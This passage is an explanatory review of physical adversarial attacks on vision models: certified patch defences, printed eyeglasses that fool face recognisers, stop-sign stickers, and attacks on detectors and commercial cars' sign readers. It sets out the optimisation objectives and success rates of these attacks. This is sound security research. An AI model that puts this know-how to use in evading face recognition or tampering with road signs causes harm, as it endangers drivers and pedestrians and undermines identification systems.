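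The published theorems prove that the masks cover every position often enough, but not that this vote returns the right label. Suppose there are 36 masks and six of them hide the patch. If the attacker's label gets the other 30 votes, the right label has exactly six and the defence returns it. But if the patch fails under one more mask, the right label has seven votes, no label has exactly six, and the attacker's label wins by 29 to 7. A certificate has to hold for every possible patch, including that one. Until someone fixes this, a safer figure for the best result is the 64.9% that Lyu and colleagues quote for an earlier rival, MSGreedyCutout.

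Even a sound certificate is limited in use, because the certified share comes from clean test images with known labels, and a camera in the street has neither. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that earlier masking defences can never certify an image that contains a working patch if they could have certified the same image without the patch. To certify a live image, such a defence would need every masked version to produce the same label as the unmasked image. When a patch works, the unmasked image gets the wrong label and the version with the patch masked gets the right one, so the labels don't match. The defence may still return the right label, but it can't certify that the label is safe.

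MRCert gets around this by using up to four masks at once, assuming that the image contains at most one patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet images with 2% patches, it returned and certified the right label for 24.8% of the images that fooled the undefended classifier, while PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, certified none of them. But MRCert certified fewer clean images, 39.5% against 53.4% for PatchCURE. Zhou and colleagues also found that PatchCURE and a leading defence of another type could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more.

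Road signs are harder to defend than ImageNet images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to normally trained classifiers of German road signs and could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A single mask can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, and without them 30, 50 and 80 look the same. When they attacked the classifiers with actual patches, the defence slightly reduced accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the larger model.

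Training the classifiers on masked signs raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because PatchCleanser's standard training already includes some partly blanked-out images, which the normally trained classifiers were not trained on. Saxena and colleagues trained each model only once, and they added every patch digitally rather than photographing stickers on real signs.

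## How did printed glasses and stop-sign stickers fool neural networks?

An attacker trying to fool a face-recognition camera or a road-sign classifier can usually change only part of a real object, and only in colours that a printer can produce. Printed eyeglasses and stop-sign stickers were more constrained than the turtle, whose designers could recolour its whole surface, or the toaster patch, which could use any colours.

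The eyeglass attack came first, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues began with a digital attack that could alter any pixel on a face. It succeeded on every image while changing each face pixel by only 1.7 on average. But when they printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9. Errors that large would hide a change of 1.7, and nobody could repaint a face that precisely anyway. The team therefore put a strong, visible pattern on thick-rimmed eyeglass frames instead, since people expect to see glasses on a face. The frames covered about 6.5% of the image.

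### Designing the frames

The recognisers in this experiment were classifiers whose labels are people. A dodging attack succeeds if the recogniser gives any name except the wearer's. An impersonation attack is targeted, because it must produce the name of one chosen person. For impersonation, the program searches for the frame colours $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} J(x + r, t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r)$$

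Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, $t$ is the target and $J$ is the usual loss function. For dodging, the goal is instead to raise the loss for the wearer's own name.

Summing the loss over about 30 photographs serves the same purpose as EOT's average over simulated transformations, but uses real changes in pose and expression. The program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step, because glasses never sit in exactly the same place.

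$TV$ stands for total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

If a pixel differs by 0.3 from the one below it and by 0.4 from the one to its right, it adds 0.5 to the total, while a pixel that matches both neighbours adds nothing. Cameras record abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels poorly, so they are more likely to capture a smoother pattern accurately. A smoother pattern also looks more natural.

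The last term is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour $\hat{p}$ and a set $P$ of printable colours, it is the product of the distances from $\hat{p}$ to every colour in the set:

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

Suppose a printer could produce only three shades of grey, with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each pixel's score is the product of its distances from these shades. A pixel of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0 because it exactly matches one of them. A pixel of 0.7 would score 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and a white pixel of 1.0 would score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Minimising the sum of these scores pushes the pattern towards colours the printer can reproduce.

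To find which colours the printer could produce, the team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the thousands of colours in the photograph to 30. Printers also get printable colours slightly wrong, so the team recorded which colour came out for each one they requested and adjusted their requests to compensate. Designing a pattern on a laptop took up to about 4.4 hours. The team then printed the pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and stuck it to an ordinary pair of glasses.

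### Three wearers and two recognisers

Three of the researchers, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, wore the glasses. They tested two recognisers, one trained to identify 10 people and the other 143, with the three wearers included in both groups. The team built both recognisers from an existing network trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities, and retrained only its final part, using about 40 photographs per person. The recognisers correctly identified the person in about 97% of ordinary test photographs.

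The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly while the team took 30 to 50 photographs per session.

| People the recogniser knew | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
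| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked in at least 80% of the photographs for every wearer, but Sharif reached 80% against the smaller recogniser only by wearing larger frames, which covered 10% of the image and were more conspicuous. His standard frames had failed in every photograph. The team suspected that the recogniser had come to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person in its training set who wore them.

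If glasses made the recogniser more likely to answer "Sharif", perhaps any unfamiliar pair would have hidden the other two wearers in the dodging tests. The baseline photographs showed the wearers without the frames, so they can't rule this out. The impersonation results are better evidence that the printed design mattered, because an ordinary pair of glasses is very unlikely to make a recogniser identify Bauer as Milla Jovovich. But there were only six combinations of wearer and target, and success depended heavily on the combination. Each percentage also comes from one pair of frames in one session, so 40 photographs are much weaker evidence than 40 separate attempts would be.

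The last column of the table shows the effect of setting a recogniser to reject any answer below a certain probability. With a threshold of 0.85, the 10-person recogniser accepted no wrong identifications in ordinary use and still accepted 92.31% of the right ones. Bauer's success as Jovovich then fell by almost half, and the two weakest impersonations stopped working. The two impersonations with perfect success rates were unaffected, even though the threshold for the larger recogniser was 0.90. A threshold like this helps against impersonation, but it does not help identify a wearer who is dodging recognition.

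Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service. They trained it on the same 10 people and tried four impersonations, each three times. All succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. The researchers added these glasses to the photographs digitally, so the experiment is evidence that an attacker can find a working pattern without seeing inside the model, but it didn't test whether the pattern would still work when printed and photographed.

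### Stickers on a stop sign

A road sign is a harder test than a face in a windowless room, since the camera's distance and angle keep changing as a car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, developed a method for this setting called Robust Physical Perturbations. It searches for the change $\delta$ that minimises

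$$\lambda \, \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \left[ J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)), \, y^*\big) \right]$$

The mask $M_x$ is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, with $\lambda$ setting its weight, and the second is the non-printability score used for the eyeglasses. The third is the average loss for the target label $y^*$ when the classifier $f_\theta$ is given the altered sign. The function $T_i$ moves the stickers with the sign, so they tilt if the sign appears tilted in a photograph.

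The average runs over $X^V$, a collection of real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. The program adds variety by changing the brightness, cropping and position. The turtle's designers had relied on simulation alone, but Eykholt and colleagues wanted real photographs because simulations can miss subtle physical effects.

The researchers chose where to put the stickers in two steps. They first computed changes using a mask that covered the whole sign, penalising the sum of the sizes of all the changes (the $L_1$ norm). This penalty tends to leave most pixels alone and concentrate the changes where the classifier is most vulnerable. They then placed a mask shaped like graffiti over those areas and computed the colours again, this time using the $L_2$ norm, which penalises large individual changes more heavily. They chose graffiti because people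 are used to seeing it on signs and tend to ignore it.

The team attacked two classifiers. The first, a four-layer network that recognized 17 common American signs, scored 91% on its test images. The second used German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and scored 95.7%. The team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the wrong label they had chosen and had correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same position.

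| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label | Success from 15 positions | Success in drive-by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

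The poster was a full-size printed stop sign with subtle changes across its surface, while the stickers went on a real sign. With one photograph from each of 15 positions, the difference between 80% and 100% is only three photographs.

The graffiti stickers worked from every position between 15 and 40 feet, and all five failures came at 5 or 10 feet. These results contradict the objection that distance defeats physical attacks. The stickers probably worked from far away because they are large, coarse shapes rather than fine texture. The abstract stickers also worked from 40 feet on both classifiers.

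Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Its probability for the wrong label never rose above 0.79 with either kind of sticker, so a threshold of 0.85, like the one in the eyeglasses test, would have rejected every wrong answer. That threshold might also have rejected many correct readings of clean signs, but the published results don't include probabilities for those. When the other classifier misread a sign, it often gave the wrong label a probability above 0.95.

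For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour from about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame of the video. Both figures for the abstract stickers are well above half, so the majority vote that Lu's group had counted on would have given the wrong answer.

### No self-driving car was involved

The car in this experiment only carried the phone. The two classifiers did not control its brakes or steering, and neither came from a commercial vehicle. People often retell the experiment incorrectly as one in which stickers fooled a self-driving car.

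The researchers also cropped each image to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. A working car would have to find the sign by itself, and its crop might be off-centre or include more background. When the team used looser, partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, which could be just as dangerous if the car fails to stop. Fooling the classifiers therefore doesn't depend on perfect cropping, although controlling the exact label does.

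The other important limit is that all these attacks were white-box, meaning they relied on access to the model's internals. The team left black-box attacks as an open question. They argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's software to get a close copy, but didn't test this.

Stickers also fooled Inception v3, a much larger network than the sign classifiers. It classified a microwave with a single sticker on it as a phone from 9 of 10 positions, and a coffee mug with a sticker as a "cash machine" from 10 of 14. The simplicity of the sign classifiers therefore can't fully explain why the stickers worked.

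### More convincing glasses

The eyeglasses group returned to the problem in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019). They trained a network to generate frame patterns that resemble real designs and fool a recogniser, rather than adjusting one set of frames pixel by pixel. To make the patterns look realistic, they trained this network against a second one that learned to tell generated patterns from real ones.

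This paper also shows that glasses with no adversarial design can cause some errors. When the team digitally added generated frames of this kind, they fooled a 143-person recogniser 26.87% of the time and a 10-person one 7.81% of the time. The researchers cut both rates to below 5% by adding images of people in glasses to the training data. They then tested the old and new attacks on the improved recognisers and on two built from a different network.

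In the physical tests, with three wearers and four recognisers, the new glasses dodged recognition in an average of 97% of video frames, against 67% for the 2016 method. With the older method, Bauer and Bhagavatula dodged recognition in at least 82% of frames, but Sharif never did on three of the four recognisers. The first experiment had therefore found a real effect of the pattern, but it depended heavily on who wore the glasses.

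The success rate for impersonation rose from 31% to about 68%, but this comparison is biased toward the new method. When an impersonation failed, the team picked another target at random, and they tried 22 targets to get 12 results. The published figures for the old method appear to cover only those final 12, which were in effect selected because the new method worked on them.

The new glasses also worked in changing light. As the team varied a lamp from the brightness of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. Transfer between the two types of recogniser was weaker, with frames that dodged one type also dodging the other only 20% to 52% of the time.

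To test whether the patterns would arouse suspicion, the researchers showed pictures of frames to 301 people. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 45% of the new patterns made for physical attacks and 34% of the older ones. They saw flat pictures, not people wearing glasses, so the results are weak evidence of what a guard at a door would notice.

### Tests on newer face recognisers

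Newer tests mostly use recognisers that compare faces instead of choosing from a fixed set of names. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. To avoid recognition, the wearer has to lower that similarity below the system's threshold.

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey forehead patch and filmed 10 people wearing it as they walked towards a camera. They had designed the patch using only the similarity scores from ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition model. ArcFace misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, an older model which they had not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

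In digital tests, simply pasting on a picture of someone else's forehead fooled FaceNet 68% of the time, but ArcFace only about 6%. The attack's success rate against ArcFace, though lower, is therefore better evidence than the FaceNet result that the pattern itself matters.

A larger test found face recognisers much harder to fool. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted patterns on 20 people's faces and took 1,120 photographs, including unpainted controls. Across 10 recognisers, the most effective pattern reduced mean accuracy from 99.5% to 80.2%, while a random pattern reduced it to 94.9%. The two versions of FaceNet lost the most accuracy, falling to 55% and 49%. All three transformer-based recognisers stayed above 90%, including the one for which the researchers had designed the pattern.

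This was a fairly weak attack because the program could choose only the colour, width and angle of simple stripes or chevrons. The results still show that simulations can exaggerate an attack's effect. When the team used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs, mean accuracy fell to 26%, compared with 80% with real paint. Several participants said that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore the paint, but the researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

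Commercial systems may be harder to fool. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide from face recognition, notes that flat accessories work less well on these systems and that anti-spoofing checks can detect such accessories. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial camera. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths while it displayed a pattern designed using other face recognition systems. Patterns from earlier methods prevented correct identification in 24% to 28% of trials, and two versions of the new design did so in 48% and 56%. The researchers report, without giving figures, that a blank screen or random pattern did not have this effect.

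A phone held against the face is conspicuous, and a guard could ask the person to lower it. The attack is more plausible at an unattended door, but an intruder there would need to impersonate someone with access. All three of these recent physical tests measured only dodging, not impersonation.

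## Do these attacks work on cars and AI models in use?

The stop-sign stickers fooled classifiers on hand-cropped pictures, but a car's software first has to find the sign, usually with an object detector. Detectors have been harder to fool than classifiers, and commercial cars harder still, at least when the attacker wants to hide a real sign.

### Why a detector is harder to fool

The object detector YOLO v2 divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. For every box, it estimates the probability that the box contains an object and the probability of each of 80 labels. It then discards boxes that score below a threshold. To hide a stop sign from YOLO, an attacker has to keep the stop-sign score below the threshold in every box, whereas fooling a classifier only requires one wrong label to score higher than "stop". The sign also grows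 and moves across the picture as the car approaches, so the boxes that cover it keep changing.

Those boxes are rarely exact. Engineers usually count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of the sign's width and still pass, because the two boxes then share 2/3 of the sign's area and together cover 4/3 of it. An adversarial pattern therefore has to work at many positions within the box.

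In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the first test of the stickered signs on detectors, reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the original photographs and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes boxes and then labels them. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The team gave no counts for the video comparison and wrote that the effect was too strong to need significance testing.

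They suspected that cropping had made the original attack look more effective than it was. Cropping every photograph to the sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes a distant sign look much like a near one and removes most of the variation a car's camera would record. The crop also removes the scenery around the sign, which a detector uses.

This was a fair criticism of what people had concluded from the stickers, but it didn't settle whether other patterns could fool a detector. The stickers' designers had optimised them for two small classifiers, so the October test showed only that these particular patterns did not transfer to detectors. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a pattern that fooled a detector, and two months later they produced one themselves.

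### The first patterns that fooled detectors

For the new attack, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to design a pattern $\mathcal{T}$ that minimises

$$\Phi(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{b} \, \phi_s(b)$$

Here $\phi_s(b)$ is the stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gives to box $b$ in frame $i$ after the program pastes the pattern onto the sign. The formula takes the maximum over boxes because one high-scoring box is enough for the detector to report the sign.

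A tiny change could hide the sign in a single image, but a pattern that worked across all the frames had to alter the sign drastically. The team printed three patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past. All three had worked digitally, but the two milder ones fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally on the road. The detector found the sign with the most extreme pattern in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for an unaltered sign nearby. The unaltered sign was smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

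The detector also found the extreme sign more often against sky (49% of frames) than against trees (17%). It found the sign in 48 of the 51 close-up frames against the sky, which would be a serious problem for an attacker if a single detection were enough to alert the car. Attacks that changed only one part of the sign mostly failed, however strong the changes were.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used stickers to fool an object detector, YOLO v2. They adapted their earlier sticker method to minimise the highest stop-sign probability YOLO v2 gave any box. At each step, the program placed the sign at a random position and angle, because their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one at the top and one at the bottom.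 They also tested these on Faster R-CNN, which they hadn't used to design the patterns, to measure how well the attack transfers to another detector.

| Detector | Setting | Frames with no stop sign detected, poster | Frames with no stop sign detected, two stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
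| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The published results include no matching figures for an unaltered sign, so some of these misses may be ordinary errors, especially for Faster R-CNN, which the team set to report only objects with a score of at least 80%. Filming also began just 30 feet from the sign. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers that distance in about 0.8 seconds, so it would need to detect the sign from much farther away.

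Eykholt and colleagues also tried the reverse attack, with stickers that made YOLO detect stop signs on a bare wall and a cupboard. The stickers worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, with the camera within 10 feet. The researchers called this work preliminary, but false signs were later the more effective attack on commercial cars.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

An outside attacker can't see inside a commercial car's model, so they have to design a pattern on another model and hope it also works on the car. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported the first such success in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They showed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs on a television screen, kept those that best fooled a separate classifier, and printed a selection for a test track in the Negev desert. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign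 reader, and did so on almost every lap. The team counted either a wrong speed limit or a fault that froze the system for about a minute as a success. The test used one car, and the 40% applies only to heavily preselected signs.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They used four cars of model year 2023 or 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five recognition functions to attack.

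The team chose three published attacks that hide signs and had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (the 2018 stickers), SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*, 2018) and FTE (2022). They built each attack twice, once with YOLO v5 as the substitute model and once with Faster R-CNN. Testing each version on five functions gave 30 combinations, and the team drove each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

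Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. They were RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO v5, and each hid the stop sign on all three drives from the car that recognised both stop and speed-limit signs. That car still read every altered speed-limit sign, and the other three cars were never fooled. FTE failed in every test, although its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

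In the original papers, the three attacks transferred to other models at an average rate of 51.6%. The two figures measure slightly different things. *Seeing isn't Believing*, for example, defines success as the share of video frames in which the detector is fooled, whereas Wang's team counted whole drives. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because the team's versions roughly matched or beat the published success rates on the models they were designed for.

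The two successes are convincing for that one car. Four other sticker designs failed against the same stop-sign function, so covering part of the sign was not enough by itself. The failures are less certain than the successes, because an attack that worked on 30% of drives would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

The tests were also limited to attacks that hide signs, and to drives at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The low speed probably made hiding a sign harder, because the car had more time to detect it. From 50 metres away, roughly where the drives began, a car takes about 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 miles an hour and about 3 seconds at 35. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high, because it counts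 every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

### Cars that remember signs

While testing the cars, Wang's team noticed that some kept displaying a sign after it was no longer visible. They then showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

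Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car makes ten independent attempts to detect a sign as it approaches. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each attempt must work on all ten, which has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time on each attempt needs to work only once, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

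Wang and colleagues turned this argument into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear:

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

They divide the distance $d$ over which the car can detect a sign into $n$ segments. The attack works in a share $f_i$ of the frames in segment $i$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so, spread evenly over the segments.

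They then reprinted the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, on the detector each attack was designed for and on six others.

| Hiding attack | Frames fooled, intended model | SysHA, intended model | Frames fooled, six other models | SysHA, six other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
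| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The RP2 attack shows why the estimates fall so far. It hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that remembers detections from earlier frames would almost certainly detect the sign. An average over all distances obscures this weakness at close range.

The direction of the correction is right, but the exact percentages are less reliable because they depend heavily on $t$, the time a car needs to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. For an attack that works in 80% of frames at every distance, against a car that travels at 30 miles an hour and can detect signs from 30 metres, SysHA is about 61% if $t$ is one second and below 1% if it is a tenth of a second. Wang's team averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. The formula also treats successive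 chances as independent, but two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will usually fool it in the next. Assuming independence makes hiding a sign look harder than it is and creating a false one look easier.

Memory also cannot fully explain the results on the four cars. The one car without a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had one. Much of the difference is probably because the attacks failed to transfer from the substitute models to the cars.

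A more recent test of an attack on existing signs provides little evidence about cars. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined their pattern to a thin band around the sign's edge, where drivers are less likely to notice it. Printed versions fooled the intended classifier in 78.3% of photographs and three other classifiers in 43% to 52%. But the researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from no more than 1.5 metres away and cropped the pictures before classifying them. Lu's group had objected to this setup eight years earlier.

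### False signs

If the argument about memory is right, attackers should have more success with false signs. A test on two commercial cars fits that prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that resemble logos or street art but that a detector reads as a road sign. They placed the posters ahead of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign on 97% of the drives. They had designed the posters on the YOLO v5 detector, without access to either car's software.

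That contrasts sharply with 2 successes in 30, but the cars, signs and attack methods all differed, so memory may not explain the difference. The new patterns also work unusually well on detectors that weren't used to design them. In outdoor videos, a false stop sign fooled six such detectors in 64% to 100% of frames.

To check whether the posters would fool people too, Ma and colleagues showed pictures to 121 participants. 21% thought the new pattern was a real sign, while 90% thought a genuine sign was real. The disguise was only partly successful, since just 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

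The same study helps distinguish between misleading a model with words it recognises and optimising a pattern against it. An earlier method, NDD, prompts an image generator for something like a stop sign but does not optimise the result against a detector. In digital tests on eight detectors, NDD pictures containing the word "STOP" produced a false detection 45.8% of the time, against 15.3% for those without it. But 68% of people also took the version with the word for a real stop sign, which makes it closer to a forgery than to an adversarial example. The optimised patterns produced a false detection 82.7% of the time. Without the part of the objective that rewards a detection, that rate fell to 0.9%, so nearly all of their success came from the optimisation.

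How a car would respond to a false sign is less clear. In a driving simulator, the new pattern caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while SIB's false stop sign and two NDD patterns never did. The simulated car recognised SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to affect its driving. Yet Wang and colleagues had estimated with SysAA that SIB's false sign would succeed 64.2% of the time on unfamiliar models. A car may detect a false sign well enough to show it on the dashboard, but too late to brake. On the real cars, both teams recorded only what the display showed, and neither tested whether a car would brake for a false sign or drive through a hidden one.
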